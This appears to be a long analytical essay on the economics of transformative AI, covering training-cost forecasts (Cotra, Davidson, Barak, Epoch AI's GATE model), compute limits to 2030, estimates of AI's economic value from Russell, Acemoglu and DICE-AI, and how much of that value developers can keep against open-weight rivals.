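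Nobody would have to pay $10 trillion, though, if the cost fell in the meantime. In Davidson's model, AI that does part of the research speeds up progress in chips and algorithms, so the more capable system arrives sooner. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year, the rate that Epoch AI's figures imply for recent years, the largest training runs would cover the whole gap in about four years. The builder could also earn money from the first system while working on the second, the kind of staged funding that Good expected in 1965.

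Davidson's median requirement for AGI was 10^36 operations, according to *GATE*. GATE's own default for AI that can automate every task is 10^36.5, with a range from 10^33 to 10^41, both taken from Cotra's work. That default looks too high for GATE, which measures effective compute relative to the algorithms of 2025. Cotra's requirements assumed the algorithms of 2020, and GATE doesn't seem to adjust for the progress in between. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, that adjustment would lower the requirement by more than a factor of 100.

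At GATE's starting price of 10^18 operations per dollar, training an AI capable of full automation would cost about $3 million trillion. The model reaches full automation because it allows computing prices to fall sharply. By default, a dollar can eventually buy up to 10^23 operations a year, and algorithms can become up to 10,000 times as efficient as in 2025. At both limits, the same training run would cost about $3 billion. Epoch AI warns that the model's outputs depend on its assumptions and are not Epoch's own forecasts.

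In GATE, a builder can also save on training by spending more on inference. With the default settings, a model that uses 100 times as much computing to do its work can match one that took ten times as much to train. This helps a builder who cannot afford the largest run, but it raises the cost of every hour of work the model does. For the hardest tasks, GATE assumes that replacing one worker takes at least 10^24 operations a year, which would cost about $500,000 at today's price of computing. The plausible range is about $5,000 to $50 million, so the AI could be cheaper than most workers in rich countries or more expensive than almost any worker.

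The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Injecting some numbers into the AGI debate* (2022), reached lower training costs by starting from existing models instead of the brain. GPT-3 had about 100 billion parameters, and he put its training cost at $5 million. A larger model needs more data and more operations for each piece of data, so training cost rises with the square of the model's size. At 2022 hardware prices, a model with 10 trillion parameters would cost $50 billion, and one with 100 trillion would cost $5 trillion. Barak assumed for the sake of argument that scale would be enough, and thought that models of about this size might be able to do many people's jobs.

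Barak was at least as concerned about the cost of using such a model. Simulating a person's speech would take about 10,000 runs of the model an hour. Simulating thought as well, and choosing the best of several attempts, might take 100,000 to a million. The larger model would then cost $1,000 to $10,000 an hour, more than almost any worker. The smaller one would cost $100 to $1,000 an hour, which he already considered barely economical.

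### What the forecasts assumed about money

In her forecast, Cotra also assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion in 2025 and that spending would then double every two years until it reached 1 per cent of the output of the largest national economy. She based this cap on earlier megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Spending would reach the cap in the early 2040s.

The level of spending on her path has been about right so far. It reaches roughly $2 billion at the start of 2027, and the trends in training costs give between $1.1 billion and $4.7 billion. But its growth rate has been much too low. Her path doubles every two years, which is 41 per cent a year, while the cost of the largest runs has been multiplying by between 2.4 and 3.5 each year.

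Cotra's limit on spending for a single training run, one per cent of the American economy, is now about $300 billion. The four largest hyperscalers expect to invest more than twice that in 2026, though across many data centres and uses. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on computing, about a sixth of the limit, and only a small part of that goes to final training runs. No developer has come near the limit for a single run, but the industry as a whole has shown that it can raise that much money some fifteen years before her forecast required it.

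Barak doubted that anybody would build a system that cost more than $100 billion to train, and pointed out that the Large Hadron Collider had cost less than $5 billion. His limit looks less plausible now that the same four companies have invested over $210 billion in a single quarter. Their spending doesn't disprove it, because they expect to rent out or reuse what they buy, whereas a training run leaves only the model. *GATE* starts from computing investment of about $200 billion a year, a rough figure for 2024. The four companies plan to invest more than three and a half times that in 2026.

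### Whether the computing will exist

A builder can only spend money on training if there are enough chips and electricity to buy. In 2024, Epoch AI examined whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that training runs of 2 × 10^29 operations, about 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4, would probably be feasible by then. That increase is as large as the one from GPT-2, which wrote rudimentary text in 2019, to GPT-4.

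| Limit | Epoch AI's projection for 2030 | Largest run, in operations |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
| Chips | 20 million to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens (fragments of words, images or sound) | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
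| Latency | Delays within current types of chip cluster | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

Epoch AI expected power to run short first, followed by chips. To estimate the power required, it started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 4 × 10^25 operations on 16,000 chips and needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10^29 operations is 5,000 times larger. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of four, less precise arithmetic by a factor of two, and running for three times as long by a factor of three. The larger run would then need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or around 6 gigawatts.

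Latency, the least familiar of the limits, restricts how much useful training fits into a few months. During training, a model processes a batch of data and adjusts its parameters before starting the next batch. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size the model learns little more from a larger batch than from a smaller one. Some of the work must therefore happen in sequence, however many chips the developer owns.

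Epoch AI judged that growth on this scale would require developers to invest hundreds of billions of dollars. That is plausible for the physical plant, since a 6-gigawatt system would cost about $180 billion at roughly $30 billion per gigawatt for the whole facility. The amortised cost of the training run would be lower, at about $100 billion with today's computing prices and less with 2030 chips.

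Since that study, Epoch AI has raised its estimate of the growth in training compute from fourfold to fivefold a year. If the capacity of the data centres that OpenAI rents grew at its recent rate for another year, it would rise from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to almost 6, though OpenAI also needs that capacity for research and for serving its users.

The other change is that the hyperscalers now routinely spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Epoch AI later estimated that a project led by the American government could complete a run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, three years sooner than the earlier study's estimate. The project would pool private companies' computing and spend a share of national output similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. Epoch AI assumed that the money and political support would be available and looked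 mainly at physical limits, so it estimated what a determined state could do without assessing whether any state would do it.

Even a rich state cannot shorten every delay. *GATE* cites a study of 635 chip factories, which found that getting from construction to production took 1.6 to 2.2 years, depending on the region. The model therefore makes computing much more expensive for a builder in a hurry.

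If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, algorithms would be about 59,000 times as efficient by mid-2030 as in 2020. A training run of 2 × 10^29 operations would then be equivalent to about 10^34 operations with 2020 algorithms, the measure Cotra uses. That is above her genome anchor's median and about a third of her medium-horizon median, so a feasible run in 2030 would fall within the range where she thought transformative AI most likely. If efficiency instead improved by 30 per cent a year, the same run would match only 3 × 10^30 operations with 2020 algorithms, which is below her short-horizon median.

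### Why the price falls while the bills rise

The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls every year, while the cost of the most capable model rises. With algorithms becoming three times as efficient each year and a dollar buying 49 per cent more computing, the cost of the same result falls by a factor of about 4.5 annually. A training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $220 million next year and $11 million in three years. A leading developer that kept building the same model would soon have many rivals selling it for less, so developers use the savings to train better models. They have also increased their budgets. At a growth rate of 3.5 times a year, the cost of a frontier run would rise from $1 billion to $43 billion in three years.

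Estimates of how fast algorithms improve vary a good deal. Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, who retrained a series of image-recognition models until each matched the accuracy of AlexNet, the leading system of 2012. The best model of 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than AlexNet, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could not directly optimise for a task that no model had yet done. She wrote that she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other.

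Algorithmic progress turned out to matter most. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra and Davidson were close on spending and the price of computing, but they expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year, while Epoch AI's data showed 200 per cent. The essay attributes much of the error to the task used to measure progress, which was matching AlexNet's performance. That task had become easy, and later research found that measured progress can differ by a factor of ten between easy and hard tasks. The estimates for language models and computer vision that *GATE* cites are slightly lower than Epoch AI's, at about 150 per cent a year (a factor of 2.5).

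John Crox, whose 2025 review the essay draws on, put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, which moved the predicted date for AGI from 2043 to 2030. This shows how sensitive the model is to growth rates, but it isn't independent evidence for 2030 because it keeps Davidson's other assumptions, including the requirement.

Falling prices turn a cost barrier into a delay. Suppose that the richest willing builder can spend $50 billion on one run. The $15 trillion run is 300 times too expensive, and at the current rate of decline it would become affordable in just under four years. The $50,000 trillion run is a million times too expensive and would take a little over nine. The second run costs more than three thousand times as much as the first, but the wait is only about five years longer. If algorithms had improved by 30 per cent a year since 2020 and continued to do so, the waits would be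 about 17 and 29 years. Estimates of what transformative AI would cost today depend mostly on the requirement, but when somebody could afford it depends at least as much on the rate of progress.

These waits assume that the trends continue. During the nine years, algorithms would have to become about 24,000 times as efficient. GATE's plausible range for the maximum gain from 2025 onwards runs from 50-fold to 100-million-fold. If the gain stopped at 50-fold, the remaining savings would have to come from cheaper chips, and the wait would be about 25 years. The blogger Nostalgebraist made a similar criticism of Cotra's forecast, which he saw as little more than the assumption that chips would keep getting cheaper. If they do so for long enough, almost any requirement becomes affordable, even one based on the whole of evolution.

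If high costs did deter developers, the price might not keep falling by itself, because better algorithms come from expensive experiments. A developer can save money by waiting only if others keep paying for that research. If every developer waited, progress would slow and the delay would be longer than the formula suggests.

### Whether any sum would be enough

All of these estimates assume that present methods, or gradual improvements to them, can produce transformative AI at some scale. If the field still lacks the kind of idea John McCarthy had in mind when he asked for Einsteins first, the requirement can't be expressed as a number.

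Barak held a moderate version of this view. He thought generally useful AI was probably achievable but would take "more than sheer scale". One reason was that small errors compound. A model that is right 95 per cent of the time has only a 36 per cent chance of getting through 20 steps without a mistake. Raising its accuracy to 99 per cent would bring that chance to 82 per cent, but might take far more computing. He also doubted that a standard model could remember months of work at a reasonable cost, or that there was enough text to train much larger models. These are engineering problems, and solutions to them would count as better algorithms in the formula.

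Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected to the whole method. He expected a change in approach that a steady rate of algorithmic progress could not capture, much as nobody could build an aeroplane in 1900 at any price but many people could by 1920. He thought that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, researchers would probably find a better one first, so he did not conclude that AI would take longer. Well-funded people may therefore be likely to get around an obstacle that money cannot remove directly, although nobody can estimate the cost in advance.

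Cotra estimated a 10 per cent chance that transformative AI would need more computing than even her evolution anchor, and thought 25 per cent would be defensible. She found 50 per cent hard to justify, because evolution was a very wasteful way to find intelligence. Populations were far larger than necessary, and an animal's survival was a noisy test of how clever it was. Machine learning had also reached useful levels of skill with much less computing. Training AlphaStar to play the strategy game StarCraft took less computing in total than, by her estimate, all animals' nervous systems perform in one second.

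This comparison suggests that some amount of computing would be enough, but it is weaker evidence about what a company could do, because evolution had a whole planet as its training environment. Cotra's 90 per cent is conditional on developers having suitable data and environments, which a developer that can afford the chips may not know how to make.

The record since 2020 favours those who expected scaling to keep working. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that progress has stayed mostly smooth and measurable, with no break of the kind Yudkowsky predicted. The largest change of direction came around 2024, when developers began to let models use more computing to work through a problem before answering. Researchers found this new technique within a few years, while working on the existing kind of model. Smooth progress so far does not rule out the need for another new idea later, because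 a model could improve steadily on every available test and still lack an ability that none of the tests measure.

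## What transformative AI would be worth, and how much spending that would justify

Workers around the world earn roughly $50 trillion a year, according to *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025). Epoch AI used a figure of $60 trillion in its study of whether training could keep growing until 2030. An AI system that could do all of this work might justify enormous spending. If it cost $15 trillion to train, the price of the run based on Cotra's medium-horizon median, and nothing to run afterwards, it would do $15 trillion worth of work in less than four months.

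World pay is only a rough guide to what the world would gain. Running the machines would cost money, and inference for the hardest tasks might cost more than the workers do. If a machine takes over a job and does exactly as much as the worker did, the worker's pay goes to whoever owns or hires the machine. The world gains the worker's free time, minus the cost of running the machine. The larger gains would come from doing more work than people do now. Developers can run as many copies of a trained model as their chips allow, so the number of people would no longer limit the supply of labour. The gain could therefore be well below $50 trillion a year or well above it, and a company that built the system would keep only part of it.

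### Where Russell's $15 quadrillion comes from

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a much larger estimate. In *AI*, a talk to AI safety researchers, Russell (2024) put the minimum cash value of AGI at around $15 quadrillion, or $15,000 trillion, and said that a trillion dollars for data centres was not a lot of money by comparison. He did not show the calculation in the talk, but he had published a calculation two years earlier.

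Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, asked what it would be worth to give everyone on Earth a living standard that people in a rich country would consider respectable. He took this to mean the 88th percentile in the United States, a choice he called somewhat arbitrary. World output would have to rise from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, an extra $674 trillion a year for ever has a present value of

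$674 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $13,500 trillion

Russell's figure is $13.5 quadrillion if the gain starts at once, $9.4 quadrillion if the technology takes ten years to phase in, and $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty. The $15 quadrillion in the talk may be a rounded or updated version of the $13.5 quadrillion. Dividing the whole $750 trillion by 5 per cent also gives $15 quadrillion, but that would wrongly include the output the world already has.

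Russell supposed that general-purpose AI, with robots for the physical work, would use existing technology more effectively and on a larger scale. He did not assume any new science, whereas the last tenfold rise in income per person, between 1820 and 2010, required railways, electricity, computers and many other inventions. He cautioned that companies or countries might hoard the technology, and that land, human attention and perhaps raw materials would become relatively more expensive.

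The calculation leaves out growth that would happen without AI. At 3 per cent a year, world output would reach $750 trillion in about 77 years anyway. Counting the gain only until then lowers the estimate to about $12 quadrillion. The change is small because, at a discount rate of 5 per cent, income that far in the future is worth very little today.

A more serious problem is that Russell valued the last dollar of the increase as highly as the first. Economists usually assume that an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer. On one common assumption, it matters half as much to someone with twice the income. The rise in output is then worth $76 trillion × ln(750 ÷ 76), or about $174 trillion a year, measured by what a dollar is worth to people now, and the present value drops to $3.5 quadrillion. But this treats the world as one average person. Most of the gain in Russell's scenario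 would go to poor people, to whom an extra dollar matters most, so the right figure is probably higher.

Any of these figures would justify the $15 trillion training run many times over, but none would justify the run based on Cotra's long-horizon median, which would cost about $50 quadrillion today.

### The value of getting there sooner

Russell's main figure ignores delay and the chance of failure. Suppose instead that full automation would be worth $50 trillion a year for ever, but only from 20 years from now. At 5 per cent, its present value is

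($50 trillion ÷ 0.05) ÷ 1.05^20 ≈ $377 trillion

With a one in ten chance of success, that becomes $38 trillion, about fifty times what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026.

Spending is justified by the difference it makes, so it does not follow that the world should be willing to spend $38 trillion. If full automation had the same chance of arriving on the same date without the extra money, the spending would achieve nothing. If the money brings the date forward from 20 years away to 19, the world gains an extra $50 trillion, which is worth about $19 trillion today, or $1.9 trillion at a 10 per cent chance of success. Spending could also raise the chance that the project ever works, and each percentage point would be worth $3.8 trillion.

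| Discount rate | Whole gain | One year sooner | One year sooner, at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $1,682 trillion | $34 trillion | $3.4 trillion |
| 5% | $377 trillion | $19 trillion | $1.9 trillion |
| 10% | $74 trillion | $7.4 trillion | $0.7 trillion |

At 5 per cent and a one in ten chance, a year of spending at the four companies' 2026 rate would have to bring full automation forward by almost five months to pay for itself through that alone. The requirement is lower in practice, because the companies' data centres also earn money from ordinary customers. But nobody knows how much sooner an extra $100 billion would bring full automation, and if the obstacle is a missing idea, the money may make no difference to the date.

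Even when the total gain from building transformative AI far exceeds the cost, waiting can be better if it would save more than the delay would lose. If a $15 trillion training run today had a one in ten chance of achieving full automation immediately, and success were worth $1,000 trillion, the attempt would have an expected value of $100 trillion, far more than its cost. However, the cost of reaching a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of about 4.5 a year. If that continued, the same attempt would cost $3.3 trillion next year. Waiting until then would save nearly $12 trillion and lose about $5 trillion in expected value. Waiting a second year would save less than $3 trillion, too little to justify the delay, so the best time to build would be next year. If success were certain, a year's delay would lose about $48 trillion, and it would be better to build at once.

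Epoch AI's 2030 study includes a rough calculation of how much consumption people would give up each year to have full automation in year 20 instead of year 30. The calculation assumes that they consume the same amount every year until automation arrives, and that their consumption then becomes infinite.

Infinite consumption might seem to justify any sacrifice. It doesn't in this calculation, because Epoch AI measures a year's well-being as −1/*c*, where *c* is consumption. As people get richer, this rises towards zero but never passes it, so even unlimited wealth adds only a limited amount of well-being. Each year also counts 2 per cent less than the one before. Consumption before automation can then fall to the following fraction of its original level without leaving people worse off overall:

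(1 − 0.98^21) ÷ (1 − 0.98^31) ≈ 0.74

People would therefore give up about 26 per cent of their consumption every year for two decades. Epoch AI put this at around $4.7 trillion a year for the United States alone, and said that the calculation rested on aggressive assumptions. If well-being were assumed to be −1/*c*² instead, people would give up only 14 per cent, or about $2.6 trillion a year. Both figures are the most that ten years would be worth to people, and don't show whether spending that much would buy ten years.

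### How GATE turns money into growth

Epoch AI's GATE model links spending to the speed of automation. In the model, investment pays for computing, computing enables automation, automation raises output, and higher output funds more investment.

The loop begins with spending on hardware, on research into better hardware and on research into better algorithms. The stock of effective compute, *C*, then changes as follows:

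change in *C* = *C* × growth of *S* − 0.3 × *C* + *I* × *H* × *S*

Here *S* is the efficiency of algorithms, *H* is the computing that a dollar of hardware provides and *I* is investment in new hardware, after allowing for the extra cost of expanding quickly. About 30 per cent of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year. Better hardware helps only with new purchases, but better algorithms get more out of every chip already in use, so if algorithms improved by 60 per cent in a year, the stock would grow by about 30 per cent even if nobody bought a chip.

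GATE then converts compute into the share of paid tasks that AI can do. Below a threshold, AI can do only the small share it does today. Above it, each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same share of tasks, until AI can do them all. For example, if the threshold were 10^32 operations and full automation required 10^36, each tenfold increase would add a quarter of the tasks still left to people at the threshold. Compute that isn't needed for training is used to run copies of the trained models, which GATE treats as "digital workers".

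In GATE, digital and human workers together produce output, using ordinary capital and, optionally, a fixed resource such as land. In most growth models, an economy can build more machines but not more workers, so each new machine adds less to output than the one before. GATE removes that limit as automation spreads, because the economy can build digital workers too.

Finally, an imaginary planner who knows how the whole system works divides output among consumption, ordinary capital and AI. The planner chooses the path that gives a typical household the best life over time, with later years counting for less. Higher output leaves more to invest in AI, and the loop starts again.

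With *GATE*'s default settings, the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, or 24 per cent of world output. That is about 34 times what the four largest hyperscalers expect to invest in 2026. Most of the money goes into chip factories and data centres before they produce much of value, to bring automation sooner. An earlier default setting gave nearly $20 trillion a year, which the post that launched *GATE* called unrealistic.

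The resulting growth is just as extreme. Potlogea and Ho found that annual growth could pass 20 per cent once AI could do 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent, which they call explosive, required AI that could do 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. In the default simulation, the world economy grew by 23 per cent in 2027, which they considered extremely unlikely.

Potlogea and Ho tried to make the model more realistic by adding some of the things that hold investment back. One was spillovers, the benefits of research that go to people other than those who pay for it. A planner who ignores much of this benefit should invest less, but adding spillovers barely changed investment in 2025. Uncertainty had a larger effect. With spillovers included, and with investors thinking it equally likely that AI could eventually do all tasks or could never do more than 30 per cent, investment fell from 24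 per cent of world output to about 15 per cent, or roughly $16 trillion. Potlogea and Ho also ran a version in which workers who lost their tasks to AI never moved to other tasks. With all three changes, the economy still grew by 12 per cent a year when AI could do 40 per cent of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies at their peak in the twentieth century.

Potlogea and Ho admitted they could not fully explain why actual investment is so much lower. Investors may fear regulation or heavy taxes on their profits, or doubt that robots will be cheap enough for physical work. They may also follow one another, or assume that the future will be like the past. Potlogea and Ho took the gap as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, to be weighed against the harms of developing it. The gap is also evidence against the GATE model. People with their own money at stake invest a small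 fraction of the amount that is optimal in GATE, and they may know something the model leaves out.

### The planner and the market

No real investor is in the planner's position. Ben Golub, an economist whose review of the model was published by Epoch AI, thought this mattered less than it might seem. With sufficiently complete markets, in which people could trade claims on every future good and risk, a competitive economy would make the same investments as the planner, except that it would not account for the effects of research on outsiders. The objection therefore matters only to the extent that important markets are missing, and some clearly are. A developer cannot charge everyone who learns from its research, and people whom automation would make much richer cannot easily borrow against that future income to help pay for it.

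Golub pointed out that the research can have harmful externalities too, such as political instability or a loss of control over weapons. He also thought that companies might invest too much in the short run if they expected the winner to dominate the market. Market investment could therefore be higher or lower than the best level for society. GATE's $25 trillion figure leaves out expected losses from catastrophe, so it is not a reliable guide to that level.

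### Work that AI cannot do

If machines make some kinds of work almost free, the remaining work limits how much the economy can produce. An AI system might design a thousand drugs in a day, but if people still have to run the trials, the number of new medicines depends on how many trials they can run. Economists call this a Baumol effect.

Slides from a Hoover Institution (2025) event give a formula for this limit in research, and the same algebra applies to labour in GATE. Suppose that AI provides unlimited free labour for a share *β* of tasks, and that workers move to the tasks that are left. Total labour can then rise by a factor of at most

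(1 ÷ (1 − *β*))^(1 ÷ (1 − *σ*))

The elasticity *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. GATE's default setting corresponds to a *σ* of about 0.61, which gives the limits below.

| Share of tasks AI can do | Largest increase if workers change tasks | Largest increase if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| 50% | 5.8 times | 2.9 times |
| 90% | 345 times | 35 times |

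With 30 per cent of tasks automated, even unlimited free AI could multiply the economy's labour by at most 2.5. That is enough for about five years of 20 per cent annual growth, or fewer if the stock of buildings and machines grows more slowly than labour. After that, rapid growth would continue only if AI took over more tasks.

Growth therefore depends heavily on the speed of automation. Machines have been taking over work for decades without causing explosive growth. The formula implies that effective labour would eventually grow by about 2.5 per cent a year if AI took over 1 per cent of the remaining tasks each year, and by 25 per cent a year if it took over 10 per cent.

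Potlogea and Ho reported that their simulations usually showed a large acceleration even with much stricter bottlenecks. But GATE assumes that AI can eventually do every task if it has enough computing power, and that it can replace people without robots or other equipment. Golub was concerned that the model keeps *σ* fixed. In reality, AI that makes experienced workers more productive today might later manage or replace them, and new kinds of work might appear that only people can do at first.

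Bottlenecks are a strong argument against a sudden jump to 23 per cent growth, but a weaker one against an eventual gain of $50 trillion a year, which is less than half of current world output. Even if AI could never do more than half of all tasks, the limit in the table would allow a gain of that size, provided AI was cheap to run and the economy had time to build the capital to go with it.

### Acemoglu's estimate

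The economist Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate, expects AI to add less than 2 per cent to American output over ten years. Harford (2025), in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?*, put his estimate at about 0.1 percentage points of extra growth a year. The investment manager ARK Invest has argued that total growth of 7 per cent a year is plausible, and Epoch AI has argued that growth could exceed 20 per cent under certain conditions.

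Acemoglu's figure is low because he expects AI to affect a small share of work within the decade and to reduce the cost of that work modestly. If AI reduced the cost of tasks that make up 5 per cent of the economy by 15 per cent, for example, output would rise by only about 0.75 per cent. GATE assumes that enough computing will eventually automate everything. The two predictions for the next few years conflict, but Acemoglu could be right about this decade even if full automation came later. His estimate is good evidence against a quick return on AI investment, but much weaker evidence about the value of a system that could do all human work.

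Even a 2 per cent increase in American output would be worth about $600 billion a year. If the gain built up evenly over ten years and then lasted for ever, it would be worth nearly $10 trillion today at a 5 per cent discount rate. Acemoglu expects a gain of less than 2 per cent, so this is an upper limit for his forecast. A gain of that size could justify a few years of heavy investment, but the four hyperscalers plan to invest more than $600 billion in 2026. If they had to spend that much every year to keep the gain, the benefit to the United States would not cover the cost. However, other countries would benefit too, and not all of the spending is for AI.

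### What interest rates imply

If most people expected to be ten times richer in twenty years, few of them would want to save. A dollar would be worth much more to them now than later, and many would try to borrow against their future income. Companies would also want to borrow to build the machines, so interest rates would rise. A standard formula for the interest rate after inflation is

*r* = *δ* + *a* × *g*

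where *δ* is how impatient people are, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption and *a* is how quickly an extra dollar loses its value as they get richer. If *δ* is 1 per cent and *a* is 1, expected growth of 2 per cent a year implies an interest rate of 3 per cent. Expected growth of 20 per cent implies a rate of 21 per cent.

Long-term interest rates are far below that level. They would also rise if investors expected a catastrophe, because people have less reason to save if they may not live to spend the money. Low rates therefore suggest that investors do not confidently expect either explosive growth or disaster within the next few decades.

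Interest rates are much less informative about small chances of full automation. Suppose a bond makes a single payment in 30 years, and there is a 10 per cent chance that people will by then be so rich that the payment is worth almost nothing to them. Buyers would pay about 10 per cent less for the bond, which would raise its yield by only about 0.35 percentage points. Inflation and government borrowing can easily hide a change that small. A 50 per cent chance would raise the yield by about 2.3 points, and a 90 per cent chance by about 7.7. Interest rates are therefore hard to reconcile with GATE's default forecast, but they are compatible with a 10 per cent chance of full automation.

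The market could also be wrong. An investor who thinks long-term rates are too low can bet on a rise, but may wait years for enough others to agree. The formula also assumes that most savers would share in the growth. If the gains went to a small group of owners, everyone else would still have a reason to save, and rates could stay lower.

### A slower path in DICE-AI

DICE-AI, a model from August 2026, supports large investments without assuming explosive growth. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026), in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows*, added AI to DICE, a well-known model of the economy and the climate. They based AI's effect on growth on past research and historical comparisons, whereas GATE derives what AI can do from the amount of computing. They considered one future in which AI resembles earlier information and communications technology (ICT) and another in which it resembles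 an industrial revolution.

| | Like ICT | Like an industrial revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income per person by 2100 (1.8% without AI) | 2.1% | 4.1% |
| Best AI investment in 2100, with weak climate policy | 3.3% of output | 5.1% of output |
| Best AI investment in 2100, with warming kept below 2°C | 3.7% of output | 12.7% of output |
| Economic gain from AI, as a permanent rise in consumption | 7% | 86% |
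| Share of the gain lost to extra warming, with weak climate policy | 21% | 27% |

The best share of output to invest in AI falls at first and then rises. Early investment speeds up research, but this benefit shrinks as new ideas become harder to find. The benefits of automation build up slowly and eventually justify more investment. In the ICT-like scenario with weak climate policy, the best share is about 2 per cent in 2050, well below its level in 2100.

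Ye and colleagues give these rates mainly for later in the century, but their other figures allow a rough estimate for the present. They report how much the world should spend on cutting emissions and the ratio of that spending to AI investment. Dividing the spending by the ratio gives AI investment of about $4 trillion in 2030 in the ICT-like future. In the other future, it gives about $20 trillion in 2025, but the published ratio is so heavily rounded that the figure could be anywhere from $14 trillion to $30 trillion.

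The second range includes GATE's $25 trillion, even though growth in DICE-AI never comes close to GATE's. This supports GATE only weakly, because both models have a planner who counts the benefits to everyone. DICE-AI also places no extra cost on building quickly, so it probably overstates how much the world could usefully spend in the first few years. The discount rate matters a great deal as well. Across the rates that Ye and colleagues tried, the gain in the industrial-revolution case ranged from 49 to 918 per cent of consumption.

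The ICT-like result may be more useful for judging today's spending. In it, AI adds only about 0.3 percentage points to yearly growth by 2100, which is closer to Acemoglu's estimate than to Epoch AI's. Even so, the planner would invest more than five times as much in 2030 as the four largest hyperscalers expect to invest in 2026.

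## How much of the value a developer could keep

The hypothetical planners in GATE and DICE-AI count every gain from AI, no matter who receives it. A company earns only what its customers pay, so a project can be worth far more to the world than it costs and still lose money for its investors.

Suppose a machine does the work of somebody paid $50,000 a year and costs $10,000 a year to run. A developer without rivals could charge almost $50,000 and put nearly $40,000 towards the cost of training. If a second developer offers an equally good machine, each can win the other's customers by charging slightly less, and the price falls towards $10,000. Both developers have already paid for training, so that cost doesn't keep the price up. The machine still saves $40,000 a year, but the employer now gets the saving. The employer may soon lose it, since its own competitors can use the same machines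 and cut their prices. Most of the gain then goes to whoever buys the final product.

### What innovators have kept in the past

In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), the economist William Nordhaus concluded that American companies had captured only a tiny fraction of the social return on the new technologies they introduced. An earlier version, from 2004, put the share at about 2.2 per cent for 1948 to 2001.

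That figure combines a low starting share with rapid decay. Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first captured about 7 per cent of the gain, and that this profit then shrank by about 20 per cent a year as others copied them. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, an income that shrinks by 20 per cent a year is worth a third as much as one that never shrinks. A third of 7 per cent is 2.3 per cent, close to his result.

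It would be a mistake to value a developer's future sales at the $50 trillion that the world's workers now earn, because the developer's own output would bring down the price of that work. In the same way, an alchemist who found a cheap way to turn lead into gold would bring down the price of gold.

Full automation in 20 years would be worth $377 trillion today at a 5 per cent discount rate. A developer that kept 2.2 per cent of that would get $8.3 trillion, or an expected $830 billion if its chance of success were one in ten. That is only slightly more than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect to invest in 2026 alone. At the same odds, the world's expected gain from having automation a year sooner would be $1.9 trillion, and the developer would get about $42 billion of it.

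A project that cost $1 trillion and had a one in ten chance of producing that $377 trillion would break even if the builder kept 2.7 per cent. Nordhaus's average is slightly lower, but it covers the whole economy, including many small improvements that anyone could copy. A company that dominated its market could keep much more. If success were worth Stuart Russell's estimate of $13.5 quadrillion, the same project would break even if the builder kept less than 0.1 per cent.

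### How quickly rivals catch up

How much of the value a developer keeps depends partly on how long it stays ahead. Some of its closest competitors release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, or about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

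The lag may be longer in practice. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives later estimates of six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven months in reasoning about how to assemble IKEA furniture. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how far behind are open models*, compared results on public tests with those on private ones, whose questions developers have not seen. It concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests suggest. Part of that difference may arise because testers pay outside companies to run open models, and some of these companies may run them badly.

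Even eight months is a short time to recover the cost of a very large project. If a developer could earn $1 trillion a year as the only seller and nothing once a rival caught up, a four-month lead would bring in $333 billion and an eight-month lead $667 billion. The developer would probably earn less, because customers take time to adopt a new system. It can renew its lead with a better model, but it must pay for another training run, and the cost of the largest runs has been growing by a factor of 3.5 a year.

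Followers have so far matched the leaders' models much more closely than their sales. In October 2026 Epoch AI found that China's six leading AI companies earned about 10 per cent of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. This is some evidence that a lead of a few months is valuable, or that customers care about reliability and trust as well as test scores. It is weaker evidence that imitation doesn't hurt the leaders, because a company that gives its model away can push down everyone's prices without earning much itself.

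Competition from open models may be growing. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argued in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the DeepSeek model that drew attention in January 2025 did almost no economically valuable work, but they thought two newer Chinese models, GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, could do many of the coding tasks behind Anthropic's growth.

Customers can also move quickly between the leading developers. Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026), a bearish commentary, describes spending data from OpenRouter, a service that gives businesses access to many companies' models. OpenAI's share of combined spending on OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 20 per cent in January to nearly 60 per cent after GPT-6 came out in September, then fell back to the mid-30s. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so its customers may be less loyal than most.

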